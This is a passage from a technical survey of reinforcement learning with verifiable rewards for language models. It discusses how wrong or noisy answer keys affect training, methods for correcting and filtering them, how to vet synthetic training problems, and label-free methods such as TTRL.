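Flipping the rewards for all responses to a question may even be a mild form of noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested this on programming problems with Qwen3 8B. Scores fell by less than one point when up to 20% of questions were flipped and by about two points at 30%, although there were only 90 validation problems and the confidence intervals allow larger losses. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi report that flipping 10% of individual responses lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues had expected individual flips to do less harm, because they thought these would only make rewards sparser.

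Unanimous groups may explain the difference. If all eight responses are correct, reversing every reward leaves the rewards equal and produces no update. Reversing only one gives that response an advantage of −2.65 and each of the other seven +0.38, so the policy receives a strong push even though the responses don't differ in correctness. These pushes cancel out on average over many problems, but they make training more erratic. J is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

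### Training on keys that are really wrong

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) challenged the idea that training tolerates bad labels. They started with a dataset from an earlier study of random and incorrect rewards. Every reference answer in the dataset was supposed to be wrong, because each was an answer that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to a DeepScaleR problem and that a checker had marked as incorrect. When Zhu and Kang read 20 of these answers, they found that eight were right.

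Some of these problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In others, the checker failed to recognise an equivalent answer. Zhu and Kang set out to remove the correct keys.

1. They asked GPT-5 Pro to list every correct answer to each problem.
2. They used Math-Verify to compare each supposedly wrong key with that list.
3. They had GPT-5 judge the keys that Math-Verify had not matched, in case the format had hidden an equivalence.
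4. They read 100 of the judge's verdicts, added its mistakes to the prompt and ran it again. In the last sample of 100 they found no errors, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

This removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems. A wrong answer on GPT-5 Pro's list matters little, since matching it to a key only makes the dataset smaller, but a missing answer could let a correct key survive. The share of correct keys in the first sample of 20 was much higher than 16.4%, though this may be chance. If some correct keys survived, the experiment understates the harm of wrong ones.

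Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on clean answer keys, wrong keys or random integers. In a fourth run, they rewarded any answer the model put in a box. Each group had 16 responses, and all but the random-integer run lasted three passes through the data. The model trained on wrong keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than the model trained on clean keys. It did no better than the model rewarded for any boxed answer, which scored 1.2 to 5.6 points higher on some tests.

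The MATH-500 result is the most reliable of the three because its nine-point difference amounts to 45 questions. On the two years of AIME combined, the ten-point difference amounts to six questions, and Zhu and Kang sampled only one answer per question.

The loss grew with the share of wrong reference answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. The trend supports their conclusion, although a difference as small as 1.5 points could easily change in a repeat run.

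The model trained on wrong reference answers beat the base model only when it had one attempt per problem. With more attempts, its pass@k (the share of problems solved within k attempts) was up to 6.1 points lower than the base model's. The model trained on clean reference answers had the highest pass@k at every k. The wrong answers therefore made the model's first attempt somewhat better but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

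Responses also became 5.2% to 23.9% shorter as the share of wrong keys increased. On AIME, the average fell from 1,343 tokens with clean keys to 932 with all keys wrong. Zhu and Kang attribute this to weaker reasoning, which the rewards during training may help explain. The wrong keys were the model's own wrong answers, so it could match them easily and received on average 149% more reward than with clean keys. It also became more certain of its answers earlier, so it tried fewer alternatives.

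### Human errors in database queries

Human errors might be less harmful than a model's, so Zhu and Kang ran a second test, on Text2SQL. In Text2SQL, a model translates a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The checker runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results.

Researchers took 600 training items from BIRD, a popular Text2SQL dataset. One of them proposed a correction for each faulty item, and another checked it independently. In all, they corrected 372 items (62%). They then trained five models, ranging from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. They tested the models on a version of BIRD's development set that the company Arcwise had corrected separately.

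Models trained on the original items scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. This result is in some ways more convincing than the one in mathematics, because the errors are real and the models come from several developers, including Meta and OpenAI, so the finding does not depend on the peculiarities of one Qwen model. But many questions in BIRD are ambiguous, and if the two sets of corrections resolve ambiguities in the same way, part of the gain could come from learning those conventions. The 62% error rate is also far higher than a carefully assembled mathematics dataset is likely to have.

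### How far the results conflict

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two sides by distinguishing types of error. Lv and colleagues flipped rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model already tended to give. Zhu and Kang similarly object to the earlier work because real checkers are usually deterministic, so they do not make a new random error each time. Gupta and Joshi find that errors a policy can learn to trigger do more harm than random ones.

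The distinction is sound, but the results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The nine-point loss on MATH-500 comes from a dataset with no correct keys. When Zhu and Kang made half the keys wrong, the loss on MATH-500 was a little over three points. Lv and colleagues lost 3.8 points with 40% of questions flipped. The comparison is rough because the models and algorithms differ and Lv and colleagues reported peak scores. Still, it gives no sign that wrong keys are much worse than the same share of random flips.

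The experiments also differ in how often they repeated each error. Lv and colleagues plotted 150 steps of 128 questions each, or 19,200 questions, from a set of 57,000. A single pass would not have repeated any question, so no flip could have recurred. Zhu and Kang made three passes through their data, with the same wrong key each time. If their keys did more harm, repetition could be part of the reason. A cleaner test would compare both kinds of error on the same model, at the same rates and for the same number of passes.

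Some results do not fit the reconciliation. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with the model's most common wrong answer, which should be the most harmful choice. Yet Qwen models trained on mathematics tolerated having up to 70% of the answers replaced this way. A Llama model got worse once half the answers were wrong, as did a Qwen model trained on graph puzzles. The Llama model's training reward stayed about the same however many answers were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising them.

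Rahman and colleagues think the difference comes from pretraining, which gave Qwen models a lot of mathematics but few graph puzzles. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments with inaccurate and random rewards. These rewards did little harm where the model was already good at the task, and brought no real improvement where it was weak. A team could therefore find that answer keys good enough for one model harm another.

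The simple derivation also fails at the extremes of Zhu and Kang's experiment. When every reference answer is wrong, J is negative on every problem that produces an update, so accuracy should fall below the base model's, but pass@1 rose. This is probably because the model learned to present its answers properly, since rewarding it only for putting an answer in a box worked at least as well.

The random integers had the opposite problem. Zhu and Kang drew each reference answer from 1 to 1,000, so it almost never matched a response. J should have been close to zero, and the policy should have drifted. The trained model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the base model, and Zhu and Kang stopped training after two passes because earlier trials had collapsed.

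They do not explain this collapse, but the GRPO formula suggests a possible cause. When only one response in a group of 16 matches the key, its advantage is +3.87, so rare lucky guesses get very strong reinforcement. Such keys also reward only whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and a policy could learn to give one whatever the question. This could happen even if nobody chose the integers with the model's mistakes in mind, so randomness is a poor guarantee of safety.

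### Correcting for errors during training

If errors are random and their rates are known, a simple formula removes their average effect. It replaces each reward r with (r − a)/J, where a is the probability that a wrong response is rewarded, b is the probability that a correct one is not, and J = 1 − a − b. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. A correct response then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0, as they would with a perfect checker. The correction also makes individual rewards vary more, severely so when J is small.

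GRPO would cancel this correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any such rescaling, so developers apply the correction after that step. A second method, called forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate, which a team can estimate by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rejected responses. With real checkers, Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over a plain rule-based reward.

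Neither method suits wrong reference answers. Rewards need to be reversed or discarded only for problems whose reference answer is wrong, and an average error rate does not identify those problems. Zhu and Kang made half the reference answers wrong and gave the forward correction the true error rate, but it still did not help.

They tried four other variants of GRPO at the same noise level: Dr. GRPO, DAPO, TIS and SAPO. DAPO discards unanimous groups and loosens the upper limit on each update. TIS, which they ran with DAPO's settings, corrects for small differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. SAPO replaces the fixed limit on updates with an adaptive one.

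None of the five variants beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on all the tests at once, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind GRPO with clean answer keys. On Text2SQL, models trained with the forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected items. The variants' failure is unsurprising, because most were designed to make training more stable, and a more stable algorithm will learn the wrong answer more steadily when the key is wrong.

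Yang and colleagues had more success by changing the keys themselves during training. Their method, online label refinement, relies on an observation about the early stages. Even with half the keys wrong, the model's commonest answer became more accurate on problems with wrong keys as well as on those with sound ones, presumably because skills learned from the sound problems carried over. After about five passes through the data, the method replaces a key with the model's commonest answer if two conditions hold:

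1. The share of responses giving the commonest answer has been rising from pass to pass.
2. The current commonest answer is also the one that has been commonest most often in earlier passes.

With half the answer keys wrong, this method raised the average score on the six mathematics tests from 35.5 to 41.9 when the wrong keys were active and from 36.1 to 44.9 when they were inactive. More than 90% of the answers it selected were correct, and dropping either condition reduced that accuracy by about 20 points. When 90% of the keys were active and wrong, the gain shrank to 3.4 points, and the model barely exceeded its untrained score. A standard technique from image classification, which treats the examples with the lowest loss as correctly labelled, lowered the average by 17.4 points in the same setting as the first result. In reinforcement learning, a low loss often means only that the group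 was unanimous.

Online label refinement can fail in the cases that matter most, because the mathematical argument for it assumes that the correct answer is initially more likely than the wrong key. In the marble example, the wrong answer, 15, is twice as likely as the correct answer, 7. If the stored answer were 12, the method could replace it with 15 and turn a harmless wrong key into a harmful one.

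### Cleaning the keys before training

Given these limits, many teams try to remove wrong reference answers before training. They usually compare each reference answer with a strong model's answers and keep the problem only if a majority match, as Chen, Yang and colleagues did, or if at least one matches, as Albalak and colleagues did for most of their sources.

Both tests keep easy problems more often than hard ones. Suppose the reference answer is correct and the screening model makes eight independent attempts. The table shows how often the problem passes a strict filter, which requires at least five matches, and a loose one, which requires at least one.

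| Chance that one attempt matches the key | Survives strict filter | Survives loose filter |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 36% | 99.6% |
| 30% | 6% | 94% |
| 10% | 0.04% | 57% |

The strict filter discards almost every problem that the screening model solves less than a third of the time, even though all the reference answers here are correct. The loose filter keeps most of these problems.

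The same figures apply to wrong keys, but here the strict filter does better. If the stored key is a wrong answer that the model gives in 30% of its attempts, the loose filter passes the problem 94% of the time and the strict filter 6%. If the model gives that answer in 90% of its attempts, both filters nearly always pass the problem. The errors that survive are those the screening model also makes. If the policy resembles that model, these errors are likely to be active, and they are the ones the policy learns most readily.

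Using several models from different developers should help, provided they do not all make the same mistakes. But requiring all of them to agree with the key worsens the bias against hard problems, because a problem then stays only if even the weakest model's answer matches the key.

The bias matters less when the policy is much weaker than the screening model. If the stronger model cannot solve a problem, every response in the policy's group will usually be wrong too, so the problem would have produced no update. As the policy improves, the discarded problems become more valuable because they are the ones it could still learn from.

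Human review can rescue some of these problems. A team might ask people to check the problems on which strong models agree with one another but not with the key, and correct the key instead of deleting the problem. Zhu and Kang's work on BIRD shows that careful review is possible, as only two of their corrections led to a disagreement that needed a third author. But it was laborious, since at least two people had to examine each item, and there were only 600. Review also favours easier problems, because reviewers can confirm a key only if they can solve the problem or follow a solution. Few people can do either for the hardest problems, so a team that keeps only confirmed keys will again lose those problems first.

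## Synthetic problems

A team that discards every doubtful problem needs new ones, and language models and ordinary programs can write them much faster than people can. The filtering rule excludes such synthetic problems unless someone has vetted the answers. But "synthetic" describes who or what wrote the problem, which is often a poor guide to whether the answer is right. That depends on where the answer came from. For example, people wrote the database questions in BIRD, and 62% of the sampled items were faulty, while a ten-line program can generate questions like "What is 48 × 17?" and compute the right answer every time.

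### Where the answer comes from

Synthetic problems fall into four kinds by the source of their answers. The table gives an invented example of each, with a wrong answer.

| Origin | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes the problem and the answer | "A 10 m ladder reaches the top of a 12 m wall. How far is its foot from the wall?" Stored answer: √44 m | A 10 m ladder cannot reach 12 m. The model subtracted the squares the wrong way round |
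| A model rewrites a human problem, and the answer stays or the model recomputes it | The marble problem, with the three yellow marbles now numbered 1 to 3. Stored answer: 7 | The yellow marbles are no longer identical, so the answer is now 15 |
| A program generates the problem and the answer | "How many whole numbers lie strictly between 3 and 8?" Stored answer: 5 | The program computes 8 − 3 and forgets to subtract 1 |
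| A model invents a task, and running code or a vote supplies the answer | "Return the second-largest number in a list." For 4, 4, 2, most sampled programs return 4 | The task does not specify whether repeats count, so the vote settles a question the problem left open |

When a model writes both a problem and its answer, the answer is only as reliable as the model's ability to solve the problem. Other models are likely to make the same mistakes, so the wrong answer keys will often be ones that the policy can match.

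A rewritten problem can reuse the original's correct answer if the rewrite doesn't change it. Suppose the original asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom could take, and the new version asks how many different groups of four he could leave behind. The answer is still 7, because each pair he takes leaves a different four. Someone has to check each rewrite, though, because a small change in wording can change the answer.

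Program-generated problems, such as the logic puzzles used to train DeepSeek-R1, are the easiest to audit because one person can read the program instead of thousands of answers. But a single bug in the program spoils every problem it produces.

Running code can verify the answers to some synthetic problems but not others. If the problem is "What does this program print for the input 5?", running the program gives the correct answer by definition. If the problem describes a task in words, running a candidate solution shows only what that solution does, not whether it does the task correctly. Agreement among many solutions is evidence that their answer is correct, but they may all be based on the same misreading of the task.

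### Big-Math's choice of synthetic sets

Albalak and colleagues excluded NuminaMath's two machine-written parts, synthetic_math and synthetic_amc, from Big-Math because neither had been evaluated separately. They kept Orca-Math, a synthetic set of grade-school problems that makes up a third of the finished dataset, because an earlier team had trained small models on it alone and obtained impressive results in mathematics.

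These decisions are consistent with a policy of using a synthetic set only if somebody has tested it on its own. Orca-Math had passed such a test, but the test did not check its answer key. It used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. A solution with a slip in its last line may still teach useful steps, so a dataset can be good for imitation even if its answer key is poor. Reinforcement learning uses only the final answer, so it depends on the key being right.

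The team did not ask for the same evidence about human-written problems either. It took Chinese exam questions, olympiad problems and forum posts from the same NuminaMath collection, for the general reason that people associate human authorship with quality. Its filters then removed 77% of the exam questions, 78% of the olympiad problems and 81% of the forum problems, but only 46% of Orca-Math. These figures show that human authorship is a weak indicator of whether a problem suits this kind of training. They do not show that Orca-Math's answers are more accurate, because most of the filters test format.

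The only filter aimed at wrong answers was weak because it kept a problem if a single model response matched the given answer. For each problem, the team drew 64 responses from Llama-3.1-8B and, for a pre-filtered subset, five to eight from Llama-3.1-405B. If the 8B model gives a particular wrong answer 5% of the time, there is a 96% chance that at least one of its 64 responses will match it. If it gives that answer 1% of the time, the chance is 47%. The team applied this filter to Orca-Math but not to four human-written datasets, including MATH and GSM8K, whose answers were already extracted.

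Orca-Math is labelled synthetic, but people seem to have written several thousand of its problems. When the team searched for exact duplicates, it found 4,229, and most involved 3,916 items in Orca-Math and 3,875 in GSM8K. More than half of GSM8K's training problems, which people wrote, therefore seem to appear word for word in Orca-Math.

Albalak and colleagues could reasonably be cautious because they had plenty of other data. But their stated reason for excluding two of the synthetic subsets is at least as good a reason to evaluate them, and they could have run the same filters on all three.

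### Three sources of answers for generated tasks

If the source of the answer matters more than the author of the problem, changing only the source of the answer should change the result. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) tested this with generated reasoning tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote small Python programs, called environments, that each produce problems at five levels of difficulty and check the answers.

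In one environment, the program fills a grid with random numbers, and the task is to find the path from the top-left corner to the bottom-right with the smallest total, moving only right or down. The checker finds this total by dynamic programming, working out the smallest total for each square from the totals for the squares directly above it and to its left. Claude might easily make an arithmetic mistake if it solved a large grid in words, but it can write a short program that solves every grid.

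The team built the dataset in several steps.

1. They collected about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "date calculation", and had Claude write eight environments for each.
2. Claude then judged each environment. To pass, an environment had to check solutions without a stored answer, or set problems that are easy for a computer and hard by hand. Claude also looked for ambiguous wording and loopholes.
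3. Claude revised the environments that failed, and the team dropped those that failed again.
4. Claude attempted the problems, and the team kept an environment only if its success rate fell significantly as the stated difficulty rose.

This left 418 environments, from which the team drew about 16,000 training problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 400 steps with each of three kinds of reward. The tests were BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 reasoning tasks, and its harder successor, BBEH.

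| Source of the reward | BBH | BBEH |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.9 | 11.2 |
| Answers Claude reasoned out in words | 68.8 | 14.3 |
| Answers computed by Claude's code | 74.9 | 14.2 |
| Checking programs written by Claude | 75.2 | 14.6 |

On BBH, the two code-based rewards improved scores by about nine points, and the written answers improved them by three. Claude wrote both the code and the answers, so the difference cannot be due to the data being machine-made. The most likely explanation is that Claude makes more mistakes when it solves thousands of problems in words than when it writes a program once, although the team did not report how many of the written answers were wrong.

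There is no such gap on BBEH, where all three scores are within half a point of each other, which is about the sampling error. The scores are also barely above the 13.1 that a program would get by always giving the most common answer for each task, so the test may be too hard to distinguish between models of this size.

The BBH gain should also be discounted somewhat. The team got many of its keywords by showing a model one problem from each BBH task, so the training topics resemble the test topics. With three worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model rose to 70.4 and the trained one scored 73.2, which cuts the gain from 9.3 points to 2.8. Part of what the policy learned was how to approach these tasks without worked examples. Neither objection affects the comparison among the three rewards, because all three share the same training topics and test conditions.

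A program can generate endless problems, but problems from one program resemble each other. With the total number of problems held at about 16,000, training on 400 environments gave a BBH score of 75.2, compared with 69.9 for 100 environments and 71.2 for 25.

### Checking rewritten problems

Vetting should help most where answers are doubtful, such as when a model rewrites a problem to make it harder but is meant to keep the same answer. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) used this kind of rewriting in *SynthRL*, with mathematics questions about images. They started from 8,072 questions and selected those that the model they were training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, answered correctly in at least 12 of 16 attempts. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a harder version of each, meant to have the same answer. They did not tell Gemini the answer, because a model that knows it may only reword the question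 superficially.

To check each new version, the team had the policy attempt it 16 times. They kept the version if the policy reached the original answer in at least four attempts, and in at least two fewer attempts than for the original question. This produced 3,380 new questions. The policy averaged 6.3 correct attempts out of 16 on the new versions, down from 15.1 on the originals.

Wu and colleagues overstate this check when they describe it as guaranteeing near-perfect correctness. If a rewrite changes a question's true answer, the stored answer becomes wrong. When the policy gives that wrong answer in 10% of its attempts, the question passes the four-match threshold about 7% of the time. At 25%, it passes about 60% of the time. The check therefore removes most of the wrong answers that are harmless because the policy rarely gives them, but it keeps many of those the policy gives often.

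In a smaller experiment, they added about 1,600 new questions to 4,000 originals and varied the check. The scores are averages over five tests.

| Training questions | Score |
|---|---|
| 4,000 originals only | 56.5 |
| With new questions, checked by 16 attempts from the policy | 57.2 |
| With new questions, checked by one attempt from the policy | 56.5 |
| With new questions, checked by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.7 |
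| With new questions, unchecked | 55.8 |

Adding unchecked questions gave slightly worse results than adding none, as expected under the exclusion rule. But checking them with Gemini was no better than leaving them unchecked. Gemini may well judge correctness better than the small policy does, but it can't measure how hard a question is for the policy. The successful check may therefore have helped as much by selecting questions of suitable difficulty as by removing wrong answers. All these differences are small, and the team reported the checkpoint with the best average on the same five tests, so chance could account for several of them. When added to all 8,072 original questions, the new questions raised the average from 57.0 to 58.0.

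### Tasks that nobody can complete

A synthetic task can also fail before its answer is checked, because the environment it takes place in is faulty. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 imitation websites, covering shopping, banking, healthcare and three other areas, to train agents, which are models that complete tasks by clicking and typing. On such a site, a checkout link might lead nowhere, or a product might cost $49 on one page and $59 on another.

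Just 48.6% of the raw tasks could be completed at all. Simple automatic checks for broken links and invalid data raised this to only 53.2%, because a site can have working links and still lack the button that a task needs. The team then had several copies of GPT-4 look for different kinds of defect; one copy tried to trace a complete route through each task. Repairing the defects they found raised the share to 94.8%. People's success rate was 36.9% on the raw sites and 91.4% on the repaired ones.

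The team trained a small policy with PPO on the raw and repaired sites, then tested it on three established sets of web tasks.

| Training sites | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired, reward only for completing the task | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired, reward for partial progress as well | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The middle row better shows the value of repair, because the last row also reflects a change in the reward. Repair raised scores by about eight and ten points on two of the tests, but the gain on WebArena was within the margin of error.

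An impossible task, like an inactive wrong key, mostly wastes training, and with half the tasks impossible, the waste is large. The result also shows that vetting only the answer is not enough, because a completion check can be perfectly accurate and still be useless if no agent can reach the state it tests for.

### From fictional worlds to real questions

Program-generated problems usually have reliable answers, so the main doubt is whether practice on them teaches a model anything useful for other problems. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LEARNING FROM SYNTHETIC DATA IMPROVES MULTI-HOP REASONING* with questions that require several facts in sequence. They used four generators, including PhantomWiki.

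1. A program invents 25 people with relatives, friends, jobs and hobbies, and writes a short encyclopedia-style article about each.
2. It builds questions from a grammar, for example asking for the nephew of a friend of whoever likes a certain hobby.
3. It finds every correct answer by logical search through the invented facts.
4. The policy receives all 25 articles with the question and earns a reward according to how well its list of names matches the correct list.

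Big-Math's criteria would exclude many of these questions because they have several correct answers. Multiple answers cause no difficulty here, because the program accounts for all of them.

The other generators produced arithmetic word problems, family-tree puzzles and puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. The team trained four models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 10,000 problems from each generator, and tested them on five sets of questions based on real encyclopedia articles. Training improved performance on all five. For the smallest model, PhantomWiki raised the F1 score, which measures overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, by 56% to 131% depending on the test. The people in PhantomWiki are invented, so training on it cannot have taught the models facts needed for the tests.

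The model could have learned to present its answers properly. To test this, the team rewarded models only for putting an answer between the required tags. This raised the score of one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, from 0.02 to 0.43 on HotpotQA, a test whose questions each need two facts, so most of that model's apparent progress may come from better formatting.

Kabra and colleagues conclude that formatting explains none of the improvement in the two Qwen3 models. The smaller model's results on HotpotQA fit this conclusion. Its score rose from 0.36 to 0.48 after training on the arithmetic problems, but only to 0.38 with the formatting reward. The evidence from the larger model is less clear, because its score rose from 0.59 to 0.67 with arithmetic and to 0.64 with formatting alone. Formatting could therefore account for more than half of its gain on that test.

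The training method also mattered. Training the smaller Qwen3 model to imitate worked solutions to the arithmetic problems raised its accuracy on new problems of that type from 2% to 77%, a higher accuracy than reinforcement learning achieved. But its HotpotQA score reached only 0.40, and imitation slightly lowered the larger model's HotpotQA score. This is another reason to doubt that results from imitation training, such as those for Orca-Math, show how a dataset will perform in reinforcement learning.

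Transfer was less consistent in two larger models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters. These models started with higher scores, and limited memory forced the team to use as few as four responses per problem, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit shrinks as models get larger.

### Synthetic and human-written problems compared

Synthetic problems may help a model, but less than the same number of human-written problems would. Kabra and colleagues trained the same models on 10,000 real questions, and the models did better than they had with the fictional ones. The advantage was greatest when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, so part of it reflects familiarity with the style of the test. However, the fictional questions can be produced without human authors or a language model, and most of the models were still improving at the end of the 10,000 questions.

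Wu and colleagues compared sets of equal size without that difference in style. They replaced the easier questions with the harder ones derived from them, rather than adding the harder ones to the 4,000 originals. The average score was 56.1 with the replacements and 56.5 with the originals.

This near-tie is surprising because the new questions should have produced many more updates. The policy had solved the replaced questions about 15 times out of 16, so most groups of eight responses to them would have been all correct and produced no update. Either the easy questions were more useful than this reasoning implies, or some of the new ones had faults that offset the benefit of their more suitable difficulty. One run of each and a difference of 0.4 points are not enough to tell which. Still, the result suggests that part of the benefit of adding synthetic problems comes from having more problems.

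For programming, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QUEST*, compared generated problems with twice as many human-written ones. Their method, QueST, extracts concepts from existing problems, combines them and prompts a model to write a new problem around each combination. To make the problems harder, the team fine-tuned the problem writer on its most difficult outputs. They measured difficulty as

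δ = 1 − the average share of sampled solutions that give the commonest output

where the average runs over a set of test inputs. If three of eight solutions agree on each input and no other output is as common, δ is 0.625.

The generated problems had no answer key, so for each test input the team used the most common output among solutions written by Qwen3-8B as the expected output. They dropped inputs on which more than half the solutions failed to run. They then trained the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems.

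| Training problems | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 14.3 |
| 12,000 human-written | 56.7 | 10.8 | 1.1 | 17.3 |
| 6,000 from an earlier generation method | 56.0 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 17.6 |
| 6,000 from QueST | 56.4 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 18.6 |

QueST's lead over the human-written set comes entirely from the hard problems. This may be due more to the difficulty of QueST's training problems than to their being synthetic, since the policy earned its lowest rewards during training on them and its highest on the human-written ones. A fairer comparison would have used 6,000 hard human-written problems.

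The result still weakens the case for a strict exclusion rule, because QueST's labels should be unreliable. They come from a vote, and the method favours problems on which solutions disagree, where votes are least reliable. Hu and colleagues did not measure how many labels were wrong. The damage may have been limited because the votes came from a stronger model than the policy, and because a program has to produce the expected output on many inputs. A policy seldom matches a faulty set of outputs unless it misreads the problem in the same way as the voting model.

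A larger comparison used imitation. A model trained on 100,000 generated problems with one solution each scored 59.4 on LiveCodeBench, while one trained on 28,000 human-written problems with four solutions each scored 56.5. The two sets had a similar number of solutions, but the generated set had more than three times as many different problems. Training on both sets gave 65.2, which is 5.8 points above the generated set alone and a larger difference than the 2.9 points between the two sets.

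### Models that write their own problems

The approaches so far use a set of problems fixed before training starts. In self-play, a model writes new problems during training and adjusts them to what the policy can currently do. *SynCo* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, R-Zero, that alternates between generating problems for one version of the solver and training on them. The paper's own system trains a problem writer and a solver together.

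1. The writer receives a summary of recent problems, the solver's results and the reasons for past rejections. It produces a problem with a worked solution and an answer.
2. A filter rejects problems that are incomplete, repeated or inconsistent with their stated answer. An optional further check solves the problem independently and compares results.
3. The solver sees only the problem and attempts it several times.
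4. The solver earns a reward for matching the stored answer. The writer earns one for a sound problem that the solver gets right only some of the time.
5. GRPO updates both models.

SynCo raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight mathematics tests from 72.4 to 78.7. R-Zero reached 73.6, and a version of SynCo whose problem writer was not trained reached 75.9. More than half of SynCo's lead over that version comes from four extra correct answers on two AIME papers of 30 questions each, so the evidence for training the writer is weak. The evidence for using the generated problems is stronger, because SynCo improved on the original model by an average of 5.7 points even when AIME is excluded.

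The writer's problems did not get hard enough as the solver improved. Of 2,940 problems that passed the filter, only 16.2% produced a mixture of right and wrong attempts, and the rest gave no update. That share fell from 31.3% in the first tenth of the problems to 9.5% in the last tenth, where the solver got 59.9% of the problems right on every attempt. The writer's difficulty labels did little to predict which problems would give mixed results, since 16.8% of those it labelled learnable did so, compared with 16.0% of those it labelled hard or too hard.

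The solver failed every attempt at about three in ten problems in the last tenth. Some of these problems may have been too difficult, and others may have had a wrong stored answer. The rewards are the same in both cases, and Yang and colleagues do not report how many of each there were.

Rewarding the writer for mixed results can also reward it for bad problems. The eight responses to the marble problem split into two right and six wrong under the correct key of 7, but they split evenly under the wrong key of 15, which makes the problem look ideally difficult. An ambiguous question can have the same effect, since the solver's answers will follow one reading on some attempts and the other on the rest. SynCo lowers the writer's reward when an answer seems unreliable, and the success of this penalty depends on how well SynCo detects unreliable answers. Checking answers matters more in self-play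 than with a fixed dataset because the writer will learn to exploit whatever the check misses.

### A narrower exclusion rule

Excluding problems just because they are synthetic has little support. That rule would exclude PhantomWiki, whose answers are more certain than those of most scraped exam questions, but admit the scraped questions. A more defensible rule would exclude any source, synthetic or not, until there is evidence that its rewards usually go to correct responses.

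Even this version works better as a default than as a strict requirement. Training on Claude's unvetted written answers still improved on the untrained model by three points on BBH, and QueST's voted labels did about as well as a larger human-written set. A team with few alternatives could sensibly use such data, but a team with plenty of well-checked problems has less to gain from it. SynthRL's results with swapped questions suggest that replacing sound human problems with synthetic ones may bring no improvement.

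Checking synthetic problems need not take much work. When programs generate the problems, a reviewer can inspect the programs, so checking ReSyn's 16,000 problems means reading 418 programs and a few examples from each. When a model writes the answers, a person can solve a random sample of the problems. If 10 of 100 sampled answers are wrong, the error rate for the whole source is probably between 5% and 18%, which is precise enough to decide whether to use, repair or drop the source. Checking samples of that size from synthetic_math and synthetic_amc would have been a small job compared with generating the 30 million responses that Albalak and colleagues used to screen the problems they kept.

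## Problems with no reference answer

Many problems have no reference answer, because writing a question usually takes less work than answering it. The hardest questions, which a strong model could learn most from, take the most work to answer. The filtering rule excludes every problem without a reference answer, on the premise that a wrong answer can satisfy any substitute reward.

A result from 2025 seems to contradict this. A model's score on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 tripled after it was trained on them without the answers. But when later experiments applied the same method to thousands of problems, accuracy rose for a while and then collapsed.

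### Rewards from votes and from confidence

Training on questions alone changes only the source of the reward. One common reward comes from a majority vote. If the N responses to a problem end in the answers a₁ to a_N, response i earns

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ is the commonest of a₁, …, a_N, and 0 otherwise

In the marble example this makes 15 the label.

Another kind of reward measures how confident the policy was while writing. A typical version is the average log-probability of the tokens in a response y:

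r(x, y) = (1/T) Σ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens and π is the probability that the policy gave to each token, given the problem x and the tokens before it. A two-token response with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 scores −0.16, while one with 0.5 and 0.4 scores −0.80. This reward doesn't require comparing final answers, so it works even on problems without short answers. But a wrong solution can easily score higher than a correct one if the policy gave its tokens higher probabilities.

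*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls both kinds of reward intrinsic because they depend only on the model's own output. Other confidence rewards multiply the token probabilities instead of averaging their logarithms. Another, called self-certainty, measures how far the probabilities are from uniform.

### Practising on a test without its answers

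The AIME result comes from *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning. The method trains a model on the questions it will be tested on. Each time a question came up, the method sampled 64 responses from the policy, took the most common answer as the label, and used GRPO to update the policy on 32 of the responses. It recomputed the label each time, so the labels could improve along with the policy.

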